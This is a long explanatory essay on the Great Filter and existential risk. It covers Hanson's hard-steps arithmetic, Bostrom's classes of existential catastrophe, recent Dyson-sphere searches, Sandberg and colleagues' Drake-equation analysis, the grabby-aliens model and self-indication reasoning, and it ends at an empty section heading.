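# Surviving the Great Filter: extinction or permanent stagnation as the main threat to humanity's long-term future

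## What are the Great Filter, extinction and permanent stagnation?

The Great Filter is whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to a lasting civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in the 1990s to explain why astronomers see no such civilisation. Humanity has not spread beyond Earth either, and it could fail to do so in two ways. It could go extinct, or it could survive, perhaps for as long as Earth stays habitable, in a condition from which it never advances, such as an endless dark age or a world that stops developing. Philosophers who study threats to the long-term future call the second outcome permanent stagnation.

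Whether extinction or permanent stagnation is the main threat depends on how likely each is and how much humanity would lose in each. It also depends on what counts as failure, because Hanson's filter concerns whether a civilisation expands, while the philosophers' classifications concern whether its future goes well.

### The empty sky and the nine stages

An empty sky is puzzling only if some civilisations would spread through space when they could, and Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that they would. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and a few members of a species are enough to try a new one even if the rest stay put. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. A society that lets its members act on different views should therefore produce some colonists, even if most people are content at home. Hanson thought that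 a rich enough society could almost build slow interstellar ships already, and that small self-reproducing probes would be possible within a few centuries. The colonists' use of energy and matter should be visible from a distance. For example, solar collectors orbiting a star would change its spectrum.

We see no sign of such expansion. Jupiter is intact, and ordinary physics accounts well for the nearby stars and for other galaxies. Hanson treated this as a single data point: no civilisation has begun a thorough expansion early enough and close enough for us to see it by now. There may still be civilisations too distant or too recent for any trace to have reached us.

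Astronomers have searched much harder since 1998, mostly for waste heat. A civilisation that runs on starlight must eventually release that energy as infrared radiation, so a swarm of collectors around a star (a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson) should glow at those wavelengths. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found none whose light they could explain better by adding Dyson spheres. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies hold swarms that catch a quarter of the starlight. The limit is not closer to zero because the sample is small. An earlier search by Brian Lacki, which Curtis and colleagues describe, covered about three million galaxies and also found nothing,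 but it could detect only galaxies hidden entirely behind very cold screens. Radio surveys give a tighter limit on a different kind of activity. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) puts civilisations that broadcast with the power of a whole galaxy at no more than one per million moderately large galaxies.

*Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined seven dim red stars within 300 parsecs (about a thousand light years) whose infrared glow resembles that of a Dyson sphere. The James Webb Space Telescope has shown that two of them each have a very red galaxy almost directly behind them, and the astronomers attribute the extra glow to those galaxies (Dorminey, 2026, *NASA’s Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*). The other five have no clear explanation yet. Even if one of them turned out to be artificial, a lone structure around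 one star would fall far short of the wholesale colonisation that Hanson expected. The searches best support the conclusion that such colonisation is absent.

Hanson broke the path from dead matter to such an expansion into nine stages, in a list he did not intend to be complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
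4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the present state of humanity
9. an explosion of colonisation

A star system has to get through every step to reach the end, so its chance of doing so is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing one step, given success in all the earlier ones. If the visible universe contains N stars, about N × P of them should have produced an expansion we could see. We see none, so N × P is probably not much more than one. Hanson took N to be around 10²², which makes P about 10⁻²² or less. The term "Great Filter" refers to how small P is.

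The Great Filter could be a series of unlikely steps, none of them close to impossible. Hanson's illustration has eleven: finding the right planet around the right star, roughly nine hard steps in biological evolution, and a last step in which a civilisation like ours either succeeds or destroys itself. If the chance of passing each step averages one in a hundred, the chance of passing all eleven is (1/100)¹¹, or 10⁻²². For a step that evolution can attempt repeatedly, Hanson treats an expected wait of about thirty billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, as equivalent to a one in a hundred chance.

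Because the factors multiply to a fixed product, a weaker filter in the past means a stronger one in the future. If everything up to the present accounts for a factor of 10⁻²⁰, humanity has a one in a hundred chance of expanding. If the past accounts for only 10⁻¹², the future must account for the remaining 10⁻¹⁰, and the chance is close to nil. Hanson suspected that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, but how much is still ahead is disputed.

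The last factor in the product is the chance that a civilisation expands, which is smaller than the chance that it survives, because one that survives but never leaves its planet counts as a failure just as an extinct one does. Hanson made this explicit by describing the final step as not destroying ourselves soon "(or permanently banning colonization)". Interstellar travel might also prove far harder than it looks, in which case humanity would have a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises another possibility, Haqq-Misra and Baum's "sustainability solution", in which civilisations that grow too fast collapse and those that last expand slowly or not at all.

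Hanson was unimpressed by older proposals that civilisations stay at home, such as the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman's suggestion that only peaceful, unacquisitive civilisations survive their own weapons. Such proposals can explain much of the filter only if almost nobody ever leaves. If nine in ten civilisations settled down for good, that would contribute only a factor of ten to a filter of 10²², and a single group of determined emigrants from the rest would be enough to start an expansion.

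### Four ways to lose the future

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could either cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to develop in desirable ways. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the science of human extinction, still draws on this definition.

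Bostrom sorted existential risks by their relation to technological maturity, which means having the capabilities to bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It counts as mature if it could develop and use such technology quickly and easily once it decided to, even if it never does.

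| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Machines without consciousness replace all conscious life |
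| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile alien civilisation destroys a flourishing one |

Stagnation comes in three forms. The simplest is unrecovered collapse, in which humanity loses most of its present capabilities and never regains them. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. One might expect the survivors to rebuild in time, so some further cause would have to prevent them. Bostrom suggests the permanent loss of a resource that recovery depends on, or the discovery of a weapon so easy to make that tiny groups could bring down any civilisation that remembered it.

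In a plateau, progress levels off without a collapse, possibly somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. Bostrom's example is a stable world regime that blocks technological change and uses surveillance and psychoactive drugs to make its own overthrow impossible.

The last form, recurrent collapse, is an unending cycle of ruin and recovery. For example, each new civilisation might reinvent nuclear weapons at about the same point in its development and use them. For the cycle to continue, the cause must be strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everybody, and it must strike every time, whatever the survivors have learned from their predecessors. This has no historical precedent. Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that every past collapse was local and that other societies carried on.

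Bostrom doubted that either a cycle or a plateau would last. If each cycle carries even a 5 per cent chance of ending the pattern, the chance that the pattern survives a hundred cycles is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. It could end in either maturity or extinction. The pattern could be expected to last only if the chance of its ending shrank fast enough over time. Bostrom thought the same reasoning applied to a plateau, with slightly less force. The argument concerns very long periods, so it does not rule out a plateau of ten thousand years.

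In all four classes, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom counts life as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is therefore not extinction in this sense if an intelligent successor carries on, whether it evolved from us or we built it. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, in a remark cited in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Greaves also requires sentience. This affects how to classify a world of machines that think but do not feel, which is a flawed realisation on Bostrom's wording because intelligent life has survived, but an extinction if survival requires sentience.

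### When is a dark age an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's first classification, in *Existential Risks* (2002), divided existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is the sudden extinction of intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but something permanently blocks its further development, which is roughly what Bostrom later called permanent stagnation. He judged a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised against giving it a dominant role, but added that a substantial slowdown in technology and the economy would be a reason to look at it again.

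In the same paper, Bostrom lists global "dark ages" among the *endurable* risks, "provided they are transitory", along with a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Endurable means that humanity as a whole could eventually recover. It does not mean acceptable, since many individuals and persecuted peoples would not survive such events. In 2009 Bostrom drew the contrast more harshly, calling a collapse that humanity recovers from "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", whereas an existential catastrophe allows no recovery.

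Two disasters could therefore kill the same number of people and cause the same destruction, yet only one of them be existential, depending entirely on what happens afterwards. The length of the setback matters little on this view. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the billions of years it would take to reach most of the resources available in space. A dark age of a thousand years would be terrible, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered with its prospects intact.

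Even "permanent" stagnation eventually ends. Bostrom describes recurrent collapse as a very long cycle that ends in human extinction without humanity ever reaching maturity. A population that cannot leave the Earth will also die out, because the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in perhaps a billion years. Stagnation then differs from immediate extinction only in the period of human life that comes first. The philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone addresses whether that period counts for much beside the lost future.

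People living through a dark age could not know whether it would end. Greaves illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary dictatorships. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has about a 1 per cent chance of ever falling. Its rule is not strictly permanent, but it would be odd to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. In the second, the catastrophe has already happened because advanced AI has made the regime's rule unbreakable, but only its inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement still hopes to win within a lifetime.

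Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value here is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and immediate, painless extinction counts as destroying all of it. Greaves deliberately leaves the fraction vague; 90 per cent would do, and 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

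The definition also gives a rule for judging a global collapse. Suppose that the survivors have a probability r of recovering, that a recovered civilisation has prospects as good as ours were before the collapse, and that an endless dark age is worth no more than extinction. The collapse then destroys a share 1 − r of the expected value. It is an existential catastrophe only if the chance of recovery is below 10 per cent under the 90 per cent threshold, or below 50 per cent under the 50 per cent threshold. Both assumptions about value could be wrong, since a rebuilt civilisation might be wiser or more brutal than ours, and a long, modest existence might be worth a good deal. But the rule replaces the question of whether the collapse is permanent, which nobody could answer at the time, with the question of how likely recovery is, for which there can be evidence.

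### Failing the filter without losing what matters

Hanson's Great Filter and Bostrom's existential catastrophes overlap a great deal, though they match only loosely. If humanity died out early, it would have failed to pass the filter and suffered an existential catastrophe. The same is very likely true if it collapsed and never recovered.

A civilisation that reaches technological maturity, lives well for a billion years and never leaves home has not passed the Great Filter, just as an extinct one has not. Yet it is not extinct, and it is not stagnant in Bostrom's sense, because maturity requires only the ability to expand. It could only count as a flawed realisation, and only if it achieved a small part of the value it could have achieved.

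Whether it would be a dismal result for humanity never to settle space depends on one's ethics. Bostrom's argument assumes, for simplicity, that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, while Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴. By that count, the civilisation that stayed on Earth would realise one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible, which is hard to see as anything but dismal. Someone who does not think that value adds up in this way may see nothing wrong with it. Hanson acknowledged that many people would prefer a stable future in which humanity leaves the universe undisturbed, but thought that even they should worry if humanity did not live "long enough or free enough" for any of its descendants to have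 a chance of leaving. Greaves points out that never settling space is not naturally described as an event, so the word "catastrophe" may not apply to it, though it could apply to an event that made settlement much less likely.

A civilisation can also pass the Great Filter and waste nearly everything that made passing it worthwhile. Bostrom's unconscious machines might colonise the galaxy efficiently, and to a distant astronomer they would look like a success. Bostrom also mentions a race for territory in which replicators burn up cosmic resources just to stay ahead of one another. If slow starships are almost within reach, even a society that plateaued a little above the present level might still spread from star to star.

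Whether humanity has gone extinct or permanently stagnated is a question of fact. People with opposed values could agree that humanity had died out, or had never reached maturity, and still disagree about whether that was bad. Bostrom accepts this, and allows that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Identifying a case of flawed realisation, by contrast, requires first deciding what a good future would contain.

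This limits what we can infer from observing the sky. A galaxy full of contented civilisations that never travel would look much like a galaxy full of ruins. Hanson's objection about reliability gives us reason to doubt that contentment could keep almost every civilisation at home, but it is an argument about how societies behave, so infrared surveys can't settle it.

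## How much of the Great Filter lies ahead of us?

The easier the steps behind us were, the harder those ahead must be. Suppose the visible universe has produced M civilisations at about our stage, long enough ago for us to have seen the results. If each had a chance q of expanding, about M × q of them should have expanded. We see none, so q is probably not much more than 1/M. But if civilisations like ours are so rare that there were no others, seeing none puts no limit on q.

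### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Anything that makes civilisations like ours look more common raises M and lowers q. Bostrom applied this to Mars in a 2008 article in *Technology Review*. If probes found life there that arose independently of life on Earth, then life would have started twice around a single star, and its origin could hardly be very rare. That would remove one of the best candidates for a hard step in our past, so more of the filter would probably lie ahead. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," Bostrom wrote (quoted in Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra's 2026 astronomy symposium paper, *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*). Complex life would be worse news than microbes because it would also rule out many of the later steps in evolution as the filter, as Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) explains in its account of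 the article.

The argument requires the two origins to be independent. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that we would learn little if life began on one planet and spread to the other. Early Earth and early Mars might also have shared some unusual environment, in which case life could have started easily on both and still be rare elsewhere. If life is older than the solar system and drifted here from another star, it may have had billions of extra years to pass hard steps, which would put more of the filter behind us.

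*Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) extended the argument to almost anything that astronomers might find. The journalist Dylan Matthews had suggested that it would be hopeful if UFOs were alien probes, because at least one civilisation would have got well past our stage. Hanson disagreed, arguing that such aliens would have advanced beyond us without becoming big and visible, so more of the filter would have to lie above their level, and therefore ahead of us. They might also be here to stop us. The only good news Hanson could imagine was a detailed calculation showing that we are close to irreversible expansion, or the discovery that a huge civilisation is already visible and we have misread the signs.

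Finding no aliens can be good or bad news, depending on what astronomers were looking for. If they find no radio signals from ordinary civilisations, M is probably small, which is good news. If they search further and in more detail for vast civilisations and still find none, the total filter is larger than we thought, and some of the increase may lie ahead of us.

Wilman and colleagues interpret some of the same possible discoveries in the opposite way. If traces of technology were about as common as traces of life, they would take this as evidence that the filter is behind us and as a reason for humanity to be confident. This makes sense for survival, because old civilisations would show that surviving is feasible. It doesn't work for expansion, because every old civilisation that never spread adds to M, so Hanson's arithmetic still holds. They also suggest that a thorough search that found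 life but no technology would be evidence of a filter ahead. That is less clear, since the filter could then lie anywhere between microbes and radio telescopes, a stretch we have already passed.

### Five locks in one hour

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our evolution is evidence about how hard it was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning, before criticising it, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Biology and stellar physics are not directly related, so it is odd that the time we took to evolve is so close to the Sun's lifetime. If evolution typically produced observers much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match would be an unexplained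 coincidence. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than the Sun's life, in which case most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late.

On newer figures, the time intelligence took to emerge looks closer to the total time available for it. According to *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, intelligence took about four billion years to emerge, and complex life has only about one billion left.

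Carter's explanation was that evolution had to pass one or more hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". These are try-try steps, which evolution can attempt repeatedly until it succeeds or time runs out. A try-once step, such as forming the right kind of planet, has only one chance to succeed.

Hanson imagines a person who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. The person is very unlikely to open all five in time, but we can ask how long each lock takes in the rare cases when they succeed.

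| Dials | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five locks open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The last lock is ten times harder than the one before it, but in the successful cases each takes about a quarter of an hour. The time left at the end also averages 0.24 hours.

To see why, let f be the chance per hour of opening a given lock. The probability density for opening it after a time t is f·e^(−ft). For a hard lock, ft stays tiny throughout the hour, so the density is approximately f for every t. For several hard locks in a row, the joint density is approximately f₁ × f₂ × f₃ and so on, which does not depend on the times. Making a lock harder shrinks this product, so success becomes rarer, but every way of dividing the hour remains equally likely. The opening times of n locks therefore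 divide the hour as n random breaks divide a stick, into n + 1 pieces with the same average length.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, give the general result. If the window lasts T, the easy steps take E of it, and there are n hard steps, then each hard step takes (T − E)/(n + 1) on average, and the time left over averages the same. For the locks, counting the three hardest as hard steps, this is (1 − 0.11)/4, or about 0.22 hours. The chance of finishing in time rises as Tⁿ. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 because a cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous. The timing of cancers has confirmed the power law.

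Hanson applied this to the fossil record in 1998 and found that hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each fitted reasonably well, which suggested seven to nine steps. The fit also predicted that the Earth would remain habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years, but later modelling gives at least a billion. Hanson and colleagues redid the estimate assuming that the Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years in total. Their estimate that 1.1 billion years remain implies about four hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply about twelve. They settled on six as a cautious middle figure. Carter had proposed only one or two.

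None of this shows how hard the steps were. A step with an expected wait of thirty billion years leaves the same trace in the fossil record as one with an expected wait of thirty trillion, just as the four-dial and five-dial locks take the same time to open.

Hanson's 1998 calculation multiplies eleven factors of a hundredth to get 10⁻²². Nine of these factors should be read as long waits for evolutionary steps. Each step had an expected wait of thirty billion years but actually took about 0.3 billion, a hundredth as long. As Wilman and colleagues put it, "The Great Filter would be time". Nothing prevents these steps on most planets, but the planets become uninhabitable before the steps are complete.

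The sum is rough. The chance of completing n hard steps, each with expected wait a, within a window T is more precisely about (T/a)ⁿ/n!. For nine steps in three billion years, the waits would have to average about seventy billion years to give the same total. More importantly, nothing in the fossil record supports the 1 per cent figure for our own future. Hanson chose it to illustrate one way of explaining the silence. If the nine waits averaged ten times longer, the past filter would be a billion times stronger, and no filter ahead would be needed to explain the silence.

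In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) put the dates of several evolutionary transitions into a simple Bayesian model, assuming as little as possible in advance about how long such transitions usually take. They found that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude". This supports a substantial filter in our past but does not determine its size.

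### Were the past steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had rejected the idea that evolution is normally fast, because he found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues suggest that a lack of oxygen did. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago. Open fires need nearly 88 per cent. The Earth has therefore been habitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent or so of its history, and we appeared fairly soon after that period began.

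Five candidate hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign of improbability. They are also roughly evenly spaced in time, as the hard-steps model predicts. But an innovation can look unique because the other lineages that evolved it died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from a bacterium around 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that produced plant chloroplasts. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

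The first success can also prevent later ones. Early cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any other organism that was beginning to produce oxygen, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had first formed.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to refute the hard-steps model. Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two steps, so they suggest other conditions for those, such as cooler oceans. They also accept that a planet's starting conditions, or the rise of oxygen itself, might be rare, in which case a large filter would still lie behind us, but it would be geological. Studying the atmospheres of other planets with telescopes could help test the hard-steps model, because if the origin of life or of photosynthesis is a hard step, Earth-like planets with plenty of oxygen should be rare.

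Mills and colleagues also write that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, which is not quite right. Hanson inferred the filter's size from the empty sky, and that observation would stand even if evolution turned out to be easy. If there really were no hard steps, biological or geological, nearly the whole filter would lie ahead of us, which would be far worse news than finding microbes on Mars. But so far Mills and colleagues have only weakened an argument that the steps were hard, without showing that they were easy.

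Wilman and colleagues review other possible past filters. The most common suggestion is the origin of complex cells. Life appeared early on Earth, which suggests that starting life may be fairly easy. Another possibility is the "Gaian bottleneck", in which young planets soon become uninhabitable unless life takes hold quickly enough to stabilise the climate.

Gamma-ray bursts can damage life across thousands of light years. By one estimate, catastrophic bursts struck the Earth about once every billion years when it formed, and strike about a fifth as often now. If such bursts used to reset evolution all over the galaxy, many planets might be reaching our stage only now. We would then see no other civilisations because none has had time to expand, and M would be small even though civilisations were about to become common. Wilman and colleagues say that testing this will require new simulations.

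### What if nobody knows how rare life is?

Much of the puzzlement about the empty sky comes from treating guesses as known quantities, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in 2018. The usual tool is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars formed each year, f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligent life, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

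*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) begins with a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to more than 21 per cent, because several factors may be low together.

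They then did the same for the real equation. In one version they drew each factor at random from published estimates. In another they set their own ranges, with the widest for the origin of life. Because nobody knows how likely chemistry is to produce something that can evolve, they let the rate vary with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude. Finally, they updated the result on different kinds of negative evidence.

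| Basis of the estimate | Chance that we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| After finding nothing around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| After finding no galaxy-wide civilisation | 66% | 54% |
| After finding that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

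The absence of visible alien civilisations lowers estimates almost entirely for steps in humanity's past. Once the lack of observed settlement is taken into account, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life drops from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stays at about a million years. Some of the factors that determine the number of civilisations must be lower to explain the empty sky, and the origin of life is the one that could most easily be extremely low. Sandberg and colleagues therefore call pessimism about human survival based on the empty sky "unfounded".

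This is the best reason to think that most of the filter is behind us, though it depends on the ranges the paper uses. These span fifty orders of magnitude for the origin of life, but only two for the chance that an intelligent civilisation becomes detectable. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion could change if that chance were radically uncertain too, or if our uncertainty about the past shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars would greatly reduce that uncertainty about the past, so the paper doesn't refute Bostrom's argument. The highest figures in the table also come from a formula in which every detectable civilisation later settles the galaxy, so anyone who suspects that civilisations usually fail to expand can't take those figures at face value.

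### What the grabby aliens model adds

Hanson and colleagues instead asked why humanity has appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If a planet's chance of producing advanced life rises as Tⁿ, where T is the time it stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps, most advanced life should appear in the distant future, on planets around these stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than fifty billion years.

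"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity apparently arose early because there is a deadline, set by "grabby" civilisations. These expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can evolve under an empty sky, so any civilisation that sees one must have appeared early.

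The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. Their speed comes from our not seeing them. Slow expanders would cover large patches of the sky, but if they move at more than about half the speed of light, any close enough for us to see would probably have reached us already. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

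This makes the total filter much smaller than Hanson's original figure. Very roughly one grabby civilisation arises per million average galaxies. At the paper's average of 10⁸ stars per galaxy, about one star in 10¹⁴ produces a grabby civilisation, compared with at most one in 10²² in the 1998 argument. We see none of the others because we could not have evolved in a place they had already reached.

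The model also quantifies Hanson's warning about discoveries. Let R be the number of ordinary civilisations for every one that becomes grabby, so that our own chance of becoming grabby is about 1/R. R must be more than ten thousand for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, and more than ten million for us to expect one that is active here now and lasts a million years. In a Twitter poll about humanity's prospects, the median answer was equivalent to an R of about 2.5. Anyone that optimistic should expect that no other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy.

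These estimates depend on their assumptions. The puzzle about our earliness comes from the power law, so it would largely disappear if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps. The estimate of speed assumes that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines might spread without any large or obvious use of energy, in which case the empty sky rules out only conspicuous expansion. Hanson and colleagues also allow for expansion that is hard to see, and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders in the sky.

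### Is our own existence evidence of a filter ahead?

Katja Grace has argued that the filter is probably ahead of us, even if the past steps look just as hard as the future ones. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. You know only that you are one of the people created. Under this assumption, heads is twice as likely as tails, because twice as many people exist if the coin lands heads.

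Grace imagines a universe with three planets and three stages of life, where we are at the second stage. A filter stops two of the three planets, and it is equally likely to come before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third.

| Position of the filter | Planets that reach stages 1, 2 and 3 | Weight by total number | Weight given that we are at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
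| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

The chance that the filter is ahead rises from one in three to three in five. If there were a million planets instead of three, and still only one got through, the last column would be 1, 1 and 1,000,000, and the filter would almost certainly be ahead.

The obvious reply is to reject the self-indication assumption. Many people think that heads and tails remain equally likely in the coin case. Bostrom takes a similar view of evolution in a passage of his 2008 article that Centauri Dreams quotes. Whether intelligent life is common or extremely rare, every observer will find that it evolved on their own planet, so this observation favours neither hypothesis. Hanson, however, considers self-indication the reasonable choice. It is attractive because it cancels the "doomsday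 argument", which holds that we should not expect many more people to live after us than have lived already. But it also favours populous universes without limit, so a theory can gain almost any amount of credibility by including more observers.

Even someone who accepts the assumption need not be certain of doom. Hanson and colleagues note that it weights each value of R in proportion to R. A filter that only one civilisation in a billion survives therefore gains a million times more weight than one that only one in a thousand survives. But the stronger filter would have to stop almost every civilisation, whatever its biology, politics or luck. If we initially think it more than a million times less plausible than the weaker filter, the weaker one remains more likely.

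Grace's example also keeps the total filter fixed and varies only its location. Self-indication favours any theory in which there are many civilisations at our stage. These include theories with a filter ahead, but also theories in which civilisations expand quietly or many in the galaxy are reaching our stage at about the same time, neither of which need be bad news for us. Self-indication does weaken the reassurance from Sandberg and colleagues, however, because it raises the odds of theories in which life begins easily.

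### How strong could the remaining filter be?

If the origin of life is rare enough, hardly any of the filter may lie ahead of us. Sandberg and colleagues' ranges imply a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even before counting the empty sky as evidence, and in that case the empty sky is no reason for pessimism. At the other extreme, if one star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, our chance of expanding would be about 10⁻¹⁶ using Hanson's original count of stars, or about 10⁻⁸ using the grabby aliens estimate. Where we should expect to be in this range depends mostly on how improbable the origin of life might be, which chemists and astronomers may eventually discover, and on whether to accept self-indication, which observation cannot settle.

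All of these figures are chances of expanding, so they leave open whether the civilisations that fail die out or live on at home.

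## Which kinds of failure could be a filter still ahead?

Many things could stop humanity from expanding, but few could also explain why nobody else has expanded. To explain much of the empty sky, a failure would have to be permanent, because a civilisation that recovers can still expand. It would also have to stop almost every civilisation at our stage and leave nothing that astronomers would have noticed.

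### Permanent, reliable and invisible

A failure counts as permanent here if it lasts until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Shorter setbacks explain little, because most rocky planets are much older than ours. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a working paper in economics, cites an estimate that the median rocky planet is 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If civilisations tend to appear when their planets are about as old as ours is now, even a setback of a hundred million years would have ended long ago on a typical planet.

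How reliable the failure must be depends on the number of civilisations. If M of them reached our stage and each had a chance q of expanding, as before, the chance that none did is

(1 − q)ᴹ ≈ e^(−Mq)

If q is 1/M, the chance of an empty sky is 37 per cent, so finding one would be no surprise. The chance falls to 5 per cent if q is 3/M, and to about one in 22,000 if q is 10/M. So a future filter has to stop all but a handful of a million civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues point out that 99 per cent of civilisations destroying themselves would do little to resolve the puzzle. Ten thousand of the million would still be free to expand.

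Several weaker dangers could add up to a strong enough filter. Six independent dangers that each stop nine civilisations in ten let through only one in a million. In *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson counts the total filter in halvings. There are about 2⁸⁰ stars in the observable universe and 2⁶⁰ within a billion light years, so something must halve a dead planet's chances at least 60 to 80 times. Suppose there are fifteen candidate obstacles, ten behind us and five ahead. If they share 60 halvings equally, twenty lie ahead and our chance of getting through is one in a million. If a single obstacle accounts for all 60, and is equally likely to be any of the fifteen, there is a two in three chance that none of the filter lies ahead.

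A filter still ahead of us must leave no trace that we could see from Earth. Most disasters that a civilisation could inflict on its own planet meet this requirement. It mainly excludes failures that spread beyond the planet, and it matters most when considering artificial intelligence as a possible filter.

### Delay or filter?

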